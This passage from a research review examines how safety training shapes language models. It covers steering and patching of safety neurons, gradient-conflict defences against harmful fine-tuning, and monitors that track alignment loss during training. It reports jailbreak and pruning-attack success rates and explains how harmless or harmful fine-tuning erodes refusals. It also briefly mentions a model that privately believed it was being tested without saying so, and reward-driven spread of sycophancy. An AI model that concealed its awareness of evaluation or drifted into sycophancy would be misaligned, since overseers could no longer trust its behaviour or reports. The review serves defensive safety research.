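Maruyama and Pace suggest that alignment makes a model much more sensitive to these directions. Their experiment can't show this, because they steered only the final model. Directions from post-training may work better simply because they come from versions closer to the final model. To test sensitivity, they would have to add the same direction to the base model and the final model and compare the effects.

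Pushing the final model's internal activity towards harmfulness could make it refuse almost everything, but pushing it the other way reduced refusals only slightly. The baseline refusal rate was about 32%, so refusals had more room to rise than to fall, which may partly explain the difference. Maruyama and Pace think harmfulness is only one cause of refusals. They cite earlier work that found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal, and the two directions in *DataShield* are also consistent with this.

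### Activity that predicts but doesn't control

Chen and colleagues have an even clearer example of activity that carries information about safety without controlling it. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from activity at the end of the prompt, whether Llama-2's answer would be harmful. Using 1,500 safety neurons, it was right 79.4% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 78.8% using 1,500 random neurons from the same layers. Yet patching 20,000 random neurons had no effect on safety.

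This makes intervention essential to the mechanistic view, even when a readable description of the model's activity is available. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. This training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked their findings with independent methods. A developer explaining a refusal has to take the same care, since a plausible description may refer to something that plays no part in producing the refusal.

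Interventions can also mislead. Patching in activity from another model may put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and very strong steering can make the output incoherent, as it did with Olmo's early directions. Chen and colleagues' random controls, and their finding that patched models still predicted ordinary text well, make such disruption an unlikely explanation for their main result. They don't report an equivalent control for the two-way patching of shared neurons.

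Some leading interpretability teams no longer aim to explain a model's mechanisms in full. Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's team, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that methods should be judged by whether they help with concrete safety tasks. He cites, for example, Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. This standard favours studying safety training by testing whether an intervention changes behaviour on new prompts, rather than by trying to explain every neuron involved.

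### How widely the new behaviour applies

New prompts matter because safety training may change a model less broadly than tests suggest. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He argues that developers need interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, as well as to investigate misbehaviour afterwards.

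Intervening on the neurons Chen and colleagues identified worked on four test sets, three of which they hadn't used in their main analysis of sparsity. But all four consist of prompts meant to draw out harmful text in a conversation. The same neurons might do nothing when a model working as an agent decides whether to delete someone's files or hide a mistake. If training changed behaviour only in conversations, a researcher who compared activity only in conversations would find a large and causally important change, with no sign that it was absent elsewhere.

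A patching experiment could test how far the effects of safety training generalize. Researchers could identify safety neurons using ordinary harmful requests, then patch those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into a less safe one while it carries out long tasks with tools. If the patched model behaves better, the training has changed something general. If it doesn't, but the safety-trained model does, other components must be responsible for the improvement on those tasks. If neither behaves better, the training didn't generalize to them, and no diagnostic computed on conversations would have revealed this.

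## Whether opposed gradients predict harm

A developer can compare two gradients before any training, whereas comparing activity inside two models requires both models to exist. Gradient conflict could therefore serve as an early warning if it predicts which training will do harm. Experiments with harmful fine-tuning data suggest that it does, but experiments in multi-task learning, where researchers have measured conflict and harm for many combinations of tasks, mostly suggest otherwise.

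### Harmful examples in a customer's data

Yi and colleagues studied services that let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. The cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 when none of the data was harmful. It fell to −0.05, −0.09, −0.13 and −0.16 as the harmful share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

Their defence, SafeGrad, computes both gradients at every step. If they conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient to what is left. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, a mixture of sentiment classification and harmful answers. The table shows what percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts a classifier flagged as unsafe. The middle column is for a simpler defence that mixes 100 safety examples into the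 customer's data.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad barely reduced accuracy on the customer's task, which averaged 93.7%, against 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is because, at a cosine of −0.05, the part of the customer's gradient that SafeGrad removes is only 5% as long as the whole gradient. That part can still greatly affect safety if it points in the same direction through most of the 1,000 training steps.

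However, the cosine is a poor guide to the amount of damage. Under ordinary fine-tuning, harm had nearly levelled off by the time 10% of the data was harmful, but the cosine kept falling up to 100%. Interpolating between the first two measurements gives a slightly positive cosine, about 0.006, when 5% of the data is harmful, yet fine-tuning on such data made a third of the responses unsafe. SafeGrad can still catch the problem because it checks every batch. With ten examples to a batch, about 40% of the batches would contain at least one harmful example, and the gradients of those batches may conflict even if the average over the dataset does not.

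Mixing alone would also produce roughly this fall in the cosine. If the harmless and harmful gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, averaging them in the proportions Yi and colleagues used would give cosines of −0.03, −0.10 and −0.15 for the three mixtures, close to what they measured. So the trend mostly reflects how much harmful data each mixture contains. The harmful and safety gradients were also likely to be opposed here, because both sets of examples come from the same collection, and the harmful examples teach the model to answer such requests while the safety examples teach it to refuse them.

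### How much of the benefit comes from removing conflict

SafeGrad's large advantage over mixing in safety examples may not come from removing conflict, because the two methods also differ in how much weight they give the safety data. The 100 safety examples make up only 9% of the mixed data, while SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step.

SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss, which penalises any change from the original model's output probabilities on the safety prompts, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, instead of training the model to reproduce refusals. When Yi and colleagues trained on refusals but kept the projection, unsafe responses rose from 4.4% to 11.7% with 20% harmful data. In a test with only ten safety examples, the projection left 31.5% of responses unsafe with the refusal loss, against 4.6% with the divergence loss. The choice of safety loss evidently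 matters a lot, but their comparisons don't include the obvious control, the divergence loss without any projection.

A first-order calculation suggests that this control might do well. If a step adds the customer's gradient g꜀ to ρ times the safety gradient gₛ, the safety loss changes by:

−η(g꜀ · gₛ + ρ‖gₛ‖²)

The second term always lowers the safety loss. With ρ = 1 and a cosine of −0.05, the step raises the safety loss only if the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. At −0.16, it has to be more than six times as long. That can easily happen at the start, because an aligned model already does well on the safety examples, so its safety gradient is short. But the safety gradient should lengthen as safety gets worse, and a larger ρ would make it offset the customer's gradient sooner. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, but only with the projection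 in place.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, did test a version without projection. Their defence aims to stop safety from depending on a few neurons. During fine-tuning, it switches off the 5% of neurons in each layer that best indicate a harmful prompt and trains the model to refuse without them. If the task and safety gradients conflict, it picks one at random and projects out the part that opposes the other. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on sentiment classification, averaged over ten runs. The pruning attack disables safety neurons in the finished model.

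| Version | Task accuracy | Success of the pruning attack | Success of the best of five jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 89% | 35% |
| Full NeuronGuard | 92% | 4% | 1% |
| No projection | 59% | 80% | 15% |
| Both gradients projected | 66% | 22% | 17% |

Without projection, the model did little better than guessing on a two-choice task, and the pruning attack nearly always worked. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that removing gradient conflict can help both objectives.

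The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Projecting both gradients also removes the conflict, and if their cosine is −0.1, the resulting update differs from NeuronGuard's by only about a tenth of one gradient's length. A difference that small should not lower accuracy by 26 points. Either the gradients were much more strongly opposed than in Yi and colleagues' experiments, or something else made the training unstable. Gao and colleagues also didn't try a smaller weight on the safety loss without projection, which is the first thing most developers would do. Their safety loss is also unusual because it trains the model to refuse with neurons missing, and this requirement, rather than refusal itself, may cause the conflict.

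### Safety erosion from harmless data

Gao and colleagues found negative dot products in a large fraction of training steps, even though the sentiment data was harmless. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 on harmless data and concluded that there was no conflict. The studies used different models and safety losses, but their results could be compatible even without those differences. If the cosine varied from step to step around an average of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 42% of steps would have a negative dot product.

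A cosine near zero does not show that a dataset is safe to train on. Harmless data can seriously damage safety, as it did in the benign fine-tuning experiments of Guo and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues. If harmless data typically gives a cosine near 0.02, a developer who screened datasets for gradient conflict would have approved data like theirs.

The two halves of this argument come from different experiments. Guo and Wei and their colleagues did not report the cosine, and Yi and colleagues' main safety results start at 5% harmful data. Training on sentiment classification may also erode safety less than training on general instructions does. Still, SafeGrad projects only when it detects conflict, so on such data it would rely mostly on the added safety gradient. One likely reason gradient conflict misses some harm is that a dot product of gradients leaves out curvature.

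Researchers could determine whether gradient conflict misses safety loss during benign fine-tuning by logging the cosine at every step of a run and testing the model's safety at regular intervals. If safety collapsed while the cosine stayed at or above zero, gradient conflict would have failed as a warning for the kind of fine-tuning that most customers do.

### Reading a small cosine

Nearly all of these cosines are close to zero, so we need to know how large a cosine could arise by chance. For two random vectors with n entries, the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. If both vectors are scaled to length 1 and the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average.

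For a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, n is about 26 million and the chance level is 1/5,120, or about 0.0002. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, but even with a million parameters the chance level would be 0.001. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore well above chance by this measure.

But most of a real gradient's length lies in relatively few directions, unlike a random vector's. If two gradients vary freely over only 2,500 directions, the chance level rises to 0.02. The gradients may also share components unrelated to safety. Both datasets are probably in English and in a chat format, so training on either one teaches the model a little about English and the chat format. This overlap raises the cosine, so a value of 0.02 could be the sum of 0.04 from shared features and −0.02 from opposing effects on behaviour.

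Noise also makes strong conflict look weak. The gradient from each batch is the average gradient plus noise from the particular examples in that batch. The noise lengthens both gradients but on average adds nothing to their dot product. If only a tenth of each gradient's squared length comes from the average gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 will appear as about −0.05. Larger batches reduce this effect, so studies with different batch sizes can report very different cosines for the same conflict.

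Interpreting a cosine like 0.02 requires knowing its spread over many pairs of batches and, as a baseline, the cosine between two ordinary tasks in the same model. Yi and colleagues plot the cosine throughout training only for data that was a quarter harmful, where it was consistently negative before the projection. For the other mixtures and for harmless data, they give a single number.

### Opposite gradients from identical answers

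*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared examples with identical answers, so that differences between the answers could not confuse the results. In one dataset, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. In the other, the assistant gives the same code, but the user has requested the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Earlier research had found that only the first dataset causes emergent misalignment.

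Giordani computed gradients for 400 examples of each kind in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using one weight matrix of the size described above. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. He concludes that the two datasets give the model "distinct and opposing learning signals", because the model responds to the intent behind the request as well as to the code.

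The opposition may arise because he centred the gradients, subtracting their average, before comparing them. Suppose every gradient in one group is (10, 1) and every gradient in the other is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either group would move the model in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. For any two groups of equal size with different averages, centring makes the group averages exactly opposite. The clusters are therefore good evidence that the two groups differ, but not that they oppose each other.

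The groups might also differ because their prompts are written differently. Giordani describes the prompts as similar in length and format, but the legitimate ones he prints are longer, and each ends with a note that the code intentionally contains vulnerabilities. He accepts that structural differences between the datasets could be responsible and calls the evidence circumstantial. A more direct test would compare each group's uncentred gradients with the gradient of a separate safety loss. If gradient conflict predicts harm, only the gradients from the group that causes misalignment should oppose the safety gradient.

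### Evidence from multi-task learning

In multi-task learning, *negative transfer* means that training on an additional task makes a model worse at the target task than training on it alone. Researchers have often blamed negative transfer on gradient conflict. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on DomainNet, a set of about 600,000 images in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Recognising objects in each style counts as a separate task.

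One study trained a small image network on one style for 25,000 steps. From that point, it repeatedly sampled a batch from the target style and one from the other styles, recorded the cosine between their gradients, and took a single step that combined the two. It then compared accuracy on new target images with the accuracy after a step on the target batch alone. Gradient conflict was only weakly related to negative transfer, meaning a loss of target accuracy from the combined step, and the loss was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed.

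Jiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. A conflicting gradient slows progress on the training examples, but it can also stop the model from overfitting them. To check this, they replaced the additional task with a standard penalty on large weights. The penalty's gradient often conflicted with the target task's gradient, and that conflict wasn't necessarily harmful either.

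A single step changes accuracy very little, so the experiment's measurements must be noisy. Most of the cosines were also close to zero, so the experiment included few cases of severe conflict. But complete training runs support the same conclusion. The table shows the average change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task.

| Method | Six image styles | Indoor scenes | Online shopping |
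|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together, equal weights | −9.6% | +0.3% | −0.4% |
| The same with PCGrad | −9.3% | +0.2% | −1.8% |
| All tasks together, then each task separately | +1.1% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

PCGrad, which removes conflicting gradient components, prevented almost none of the drop in accuracy on the image styles. The drop was largest for quick drawings, where accuracy was 73.0% when the model trained on them alone, 50.8% with equal weights and 50.4% with PCGrad. Training on everything and then on the target task avoided the drop without comparing gradients. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the additional data making the training set less like the test set, which projecting gradients cannot fix.

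Results on language tasks are similar. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, trained versions of T5, an older language model, on two collections of eight or nine tasks. In one experiment, they varied the prompt that tells the model which task to do. Models without a prompt had slightly less directional conflict late in training but performed worse, averaging 69.7 on the first collection, against 75.6 for models given a short label for each task. The models without a prompt probably scored lower because they couldn't tell the tasks apart.

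Mueller and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict, particularly in the size of the gradients, rarely predicted negative transfer. But they averaged directional conflict over all pairs of tasks, so their measure can't show whether scores fell most on the tasks with the most opposed gradients. A single average also can't explain why joint training with task labels raised the score on one inference task from 59.3 to 68.5 but lowered the score on another from 80.6 to 79.0.

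*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024), a later study from the same group, varied the additional tasks more systematically, using several image collections and one set of language tasks. The researchers found that more gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation, as the theory predicts, but had little or no correlation with performance on new data. The benefit or harm of joint training appeared within a few epochs (passes through the data). At the same training loss, the jointly trained model already did better or worse on new examples than the model trained on one task. The researchers also cite two earlier studies in which specialised methods such as PCGrad did not consistently beat a plain sum of the losses.

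This evidence counts most against methods such as SafeGrad and NeuronGuard, which train on two objectives at once and assume that the protection comes from removing conflict. It counts less against using conflict to predict the alignment tax. When developers train only on safety data, the model can't overfit mathematics problems it never trains on, so a conflicting gradient has no overfitting to prevent. In that case, the link the 2024 study found between conflict and optimisation is more relevant. Even so, Cai and colleagues' result for gradients alone gives no sign that safety training is an exception, though the result is weak evidence because it covers only four groups of heads.

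### Tasks measured on different examples

Some of the disagreement in multi-task learning may come from comparing gradients computed on different examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) studied networks that predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity and side effects. Each property is a task. For every pair of tasks, the paper compared the cosine between their gradients with the correlation between the measured properties.

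On a dataset of 27 types of side effect, in which every drug has a label for every type, the two agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.94). The researchers then split the drugs so that the tasks shared fewer and fewer of them. Above 40% overlap, the correlation stayed above 0.65, but below 30% it fell under 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Gradient similarity also predicted whether training on two properties together would help (r = 0.71). The results on images may have differed because each style in DomainNet has its own images, so the tasks there shared no examples.

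The cosine between two tasks' gradients depends partly on whether the tasks are measured on the same examples. Suppose that improving the prediction for molecule A moves the weights along (1, 0), and for molecule B along (0, 1). If two identical tasks are both measured on both molecules, each has the gradient (1, 1), and their cosine is 1. If one task is measured only on A and the other only on B, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0 although the tasks are the same.

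The same example shows that overlap isn't always required. If B resembles A, so that its direction is (0.9, 0.44), the cosine is about 0.9 even with no shared molecules. Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients on separate samples carry no information about how tasks are related, but two large random samples from the same source would give nearly the same average gradient. Their results also vary. A set of protein-binding tasks with an average overlap of 20% still gave a correlation of 0.67, which they attribute to the pairs with more overlap, while other datasets with full overlap gave correlations as low as 0.61.

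The figure of 0.94 is also less surprising than it looks, because each task's gradient on a shared molecule is proportional to its prediction error. Tasks with correlated labels tend to have correlated errors, and therefore similar gradients. Zhang and Cheng recognise that this comparison could be circular, and report a correlation of 0.63 on artificial tasks whose relationships they designed.

Safety prompts are largely requests for malware or weapons, while utility prompts are largely about algebra and general knowledge. The two datasets share no prompts, so their overlap is zero by Zhang and Cheng's definition. If the finding carries over to language models, the cosine between the two gradients reflects differences in both the objectives and the texts, and a value near zero may mean only that the prompts are about different things.

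That limits what we can infer about the objectives from a cosine, but the dot product still estimates, to first order, how a small safety step will change the loss on the utility prompts, whatever either set of prompts is about. So a negative value can be a valid warning about a particular dataset without showing that refusing harmful requests and doing mathematics are inherently opposed. Rewriting the safety examples in a different style might remove the conflict, which would fit the earlier evidence that examples closer to the model's own output reduce the tax.

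Applying the molecular result to language models is an inference, and some evidence goes against it. Both He et al. and Paulo et al. found that gradient similarity helped identify the most damaging training examples in language models, even though the prompts being compared differed. A pretrained language model represents many different texts in similar ways, so prompts may not have to match as closely as molecules do in a small network.

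A developer could reduce the problem by computing two gradients for each harmful prompt, one for a refusal and one for a compliant answer, and subtracting the second from the first. This would cancel much of the effect of the prompt's topic and wording, leaving mainly the difference between refusing and complying. The dot product of that difference with the utility gradient would better measure whether refusal itself conflicts with mathematics. The result would still depend on which mathematics problems the developer chose, and refusals usually differ from compliant answers in length and style as well as in safety.

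## Whether a measurement taken before training stays valid

A gradient comparison describes a model at one set of weights, but training then changes those weights hundreds or thousands of times. Cai and colleagues' map of attention heads, for example, stays fixed while training alters the heads it describes. Springer and colleagues argue that early measurements fail for a systematic reason. In their theory, fine-tuning can start at right angles to the directions that safety depends on and still curve towards them.

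### Why curvature matters in an aligned model

An aligned model's average safety gradient is close to zero, so the gradient measured on a batch of prompts is mostly noise. That may be one reason Yi and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.02 on harmless data.

The damage from a small weight change Δθ then depends on curvature. In the idealised model that Springer and colleagues use, the average log-probability of the desired answers falls by about:

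½Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher matrix for the safety prompts. Suppose F has the value 100 for one weight, 0.01 for another, and no interaction between them. Moving the first, more sensitive weight by 0.1 causes damage of 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount causes damage of 0.00005.

If only a few directions matter, a move in a random direction would do almost no damage. The theory therefore has to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often does so much damage.

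### How a path can curve into sensitive directions

The explanation that Springer and colleagues offer requires three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient g starts almost at right angles to those directions.
- Curvature coupling: the fine-tuning loss curves in a way that turns the path towards them.

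To see what follows, treat training as smooth motion in which the weights move with velocity −g. As they move, g itself changes at the rate −Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The velocity therefore changes at the rate +Hg, and after a short time t the weights have moved by:

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Let P be the projection onto the sensitive directions. Initial orthogonality makes Pg almost zero, so the drift in those directions is about ½t²PHg. Damage grows as the square of drift, so it grows as t⁴. If γ is the length of F^½PHg, which measures the coupling weighted by sensitivity, the damage is about ½(½γt²)², or γ²t⁴/8.

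A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Both start at zero. The safety loss is 50x², so only x matters to safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −y − xy. The first fine-tuning step changes only y, but once y is positive, the term −xy makes later steps raise x as well.

| Time | Drift in x | Rise in safety loss | Cosine of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
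| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.33 | −0.36 |

Doubling the time multiplies the damage by about 16. A model that followed this law would look stable for a while and then seem to fail suddenly, as some models do. The cosine is undefined at the start because the safety gradient is zero, but it turns negative as soon as the weights move. In this example, gradient conflict is a good warning if someone measures it again during training.

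### What the proof leaves open

Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" is true at most when all three conditions hold, and only for an initial period whose length the theorem does not specify. Many fine-tuning runs could violate one of the conditions or last much longer than that period.

The proof also has a gap. The damage formula leaves out terms of order Δθ³, and because Δθ grows in proportion to t, those terms could be of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the proof as written does not guarantee any damage.

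The gap matters because the safe region can curve too. Suppose refusals depend only on x − y², and fine-tuning moves the weights along y = t and x = t². All three conditions can hold at the start, but x − y² stays at zero, so refusals don't change. An appendix to the paper covers the case where sensitive directions rotate during training, and in that case the result holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation. The main text describes rotation as a minor correction, but the effects of coupling and rotation both grow as t², and the paper measures neither.

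Springer and colleagues say that measuring the coupling would take too much computation. That is true of computing the whole Hessian, but the condition needs only the product Hg. One can estimate Hg by taking the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, taking the gradient again on the same data, and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the move. This requires computing about one extra gradient, so testing the condition on small models seems quite feasible.

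### The Overlap Score

To test low-rank sensitivity experimentally, Springer and colleagues computed safety gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed those for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. They found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because 100 answers can produce at most 100 directions with nonzero sensitivity. Guo and colleagues made a more useful comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 safety prompts and 100 science prompts. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity in the top 64 directions for safety, compared with 27% for science.

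To find out whether sensitivity predicts harm, Springer and colleagues defined an *Overlap Score* for each weight matrix:

OS = (RΔw)ᵀ F (RΔw)

Δw is the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, written as one long list, and R is the random projection that compresses it. Apart from the factor of ½ and the compression, this is the damage formula. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and another model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

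| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| General instructions selected by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
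| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When they trained all the weights, the score separated the bad advice and the explicitly harmful answers from the ordinary data fairly well, but the general instructions selected by gradient scored about the same as the ordinary data. This failure matters because those instructions look harmless but do great damage, so they are the examples developers most need to be warned about. He et al. had found them with a plain gradient comparison, made before training on a different, older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet the curvature score failed to flag them.

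With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or that curvature coupling matters more under LoRA. They did not test either explanation. The LoRA results also contradict their statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after fine-tuning on summaries and on mathematics.

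The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but the score depends on the finished weight change, so nobody can compute it until training is over. By then a developer could test the model on harmful requests. To show that the score forecasts harm, researchers would need to compute it after the first few training steps and compare it with the harm at the end. The score would also have to predict harm better than the size of the update alone, because it quadruples when the weights move twice as far in the same direction. The paper makes no such comparison. It also doesn't test the t⁴ law, because it reports harmfulness only at the end of training.

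### How quickly the sensitive parts change

A map of sensitive weights can become outdated quickly, whether or not the t⁴ law holds. Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In the matrix that produces the last MLP layer's output, sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for science questions. In the middle layers, sensitivity for safety fell. A developer who protected the parts that were most sensitive in the first measurement could therefore have protected the wrong ones.

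Some of this rise may be a result of lost safety rather than a cause of it. Guo and colleagues compute sensitivity from the gradients of fixed refusals, and these gradients shrink as refusals become more likely. If a single number determines the probability p of refusing, the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability is (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Any loss of refusals therefore raises the measured sensitivity, although this does not explain why it rose only in the last layers. For the same reason, a well-aligned model can look insensitive. Safety training had lowered the measured sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers.

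Gradients measured before training still gave some indication of relative risk in these experiments, but fine-tuning on data they rated low-risk still made the models much less safe. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 instructions whose gradients looked least dangerous, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on them. Before fine-tuning, at most 6.2% of harmful requests succeeded on any version. Afterward, 53% to 55% succeeded with He and colleagues' method, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random instructions. With the other method the range was 62% to 71%, and one version ended up less safe than it did with random data.

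A short trial run can also make training look safer than it is. When Guo and colleagues trained the standard Llama model with LoRA, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% with 5,000.

Training on openly harmful data also moves the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked these directions in Llama-3.1-8B as it trained on ten harmful examples. The directions moved steadily away from their starting positions, and harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less.

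### Large gradients as a warning

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tests a simpler measurement, the length of each training example's gradient in the aligned model. The researchers used different methods to choose 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, then fine-tuned two models on the chosen instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

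| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Examples with the smallest gradients were safer still. In a longer test, the researchers trained three models on four tasks in sequence. Harmful requests succeeded 3% to 13% of the time with the smallest-gradient examples, against 6% to 18% with examples near the median. The models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks. Gradient length was better here than most measurements in this field at ranking harmless data by how much damage it will do.

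The explanation may simply be answer length. The examples with the largest gradients had answers of about 12 tokens on average, compared with 55 for those near the median and 202 for those with the smallest. The researchers think the gradients are large because the aligned model tends to write longer answers. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit by removing short answers, without computing any gradients, but the paper does not test this.

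The researchers theorize that large gradients pull a model back towards its pretrained state, but their evidence is modest. In the parts of the last layer where they found an effect, the correlation between a gradient's length and how far it pointed towards the pretrained state was between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no correlation in the middle layers.

They also tried clipping, which caps the length of each update's gradient. At best, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples reduced it to 10.2%. They conclude that the problem is the examples rather than the size of the gradients. But they trained with AdamW, which rescales every step by the size of recent gradients. Capping most of the gradients at the same length changes AdamW's steps very little, so clipping was a poor test of whether gradient size matters.

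In the longer test, the method recalculated gradients for each batch instead of using the ranking made before training. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches in the same run, so it is unclear how soon such a ranking stops being useful.

### Monitoring a model while it trains

If measurements taken before training stop being valid, they can be repeated during training. In an informal 2026 experiment, a monitor tracked the gradients and internal activity of a very small transformer while it trained on an unrelated task. The model had already learned an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour. In all three runs, the monitor raised an alarm at step 60. This was before refusals collapsed, at steps 210, 300 and 2,000, but after accuracy on the ordinary skill had fallen below 90%, between steps 10 and 20.

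The monitor raised an alarm before refusals were lost, but it did so at the same step each time, so the alarm did not help predict when the loss would happen. When the new task used a different vocabulary, the monitor also raised an alarm in two runs where refusals survived. The model's preference for refusing had weakened by about a third in that condition, so the monitor had detected a real change that did not alter behaviour. Three runs of a toy model are very little evidence about large models.

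In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions and measured how well the models' internal activity separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85% to zero and the separation disappeared. In WildGuard, refusals fell from 35% to 5%, but the separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. A developer who monitored only the separation would have missed this failure. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard went from seven refusals to one.

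Their defence penalises changes along safety directions found before training. Every 20 steps, it also measures the cosine between the task gradient and the penalty's gradient, and strengthens the penalty if the two conflict. This adjustment can only have had a very small effect. Training lasted about 190 steps, which allows nine adjustments. By their formula, these would strengthen the penalty by only about 25% in total even if the cosine were −1 every time, and by about 2% at a more typical −0.1. The defence restored refusals in Granite Guardian to 75%, but nearly all of that improvement must come from the rest of the method.

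Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the best detection results in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked movement along seven fixed, alignment-related directions in the internal activity of four models during LoRA training. Across 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. So a reference chosen before training can remain useful while the model changes.

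Harmless fine-tuning also moved the models a long way along these directions, though the pattern across all seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training. Nghiem and colleagues add that their monitor may need to be recalibrated to work reliably in a new training setup. The monitor detects misalignment at a checkpoint, which is easier than predicting it from the weights before training starts.

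### Tracking side effects of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples, so the data changes along with the weights. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how this can spread a trait that the reward does not target, such as sycophancy. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Since ω averages 1 over the model's answers, the change in the average level of the trait is:

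ΔT = average of ωs − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, the first and third of which are sycophantic, and a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The covariance between sycophancy and these multipliers is 0.05, so sycophancy rises from 50% to 55%. The multipliers depend on how the model generalises as well as on the reward.

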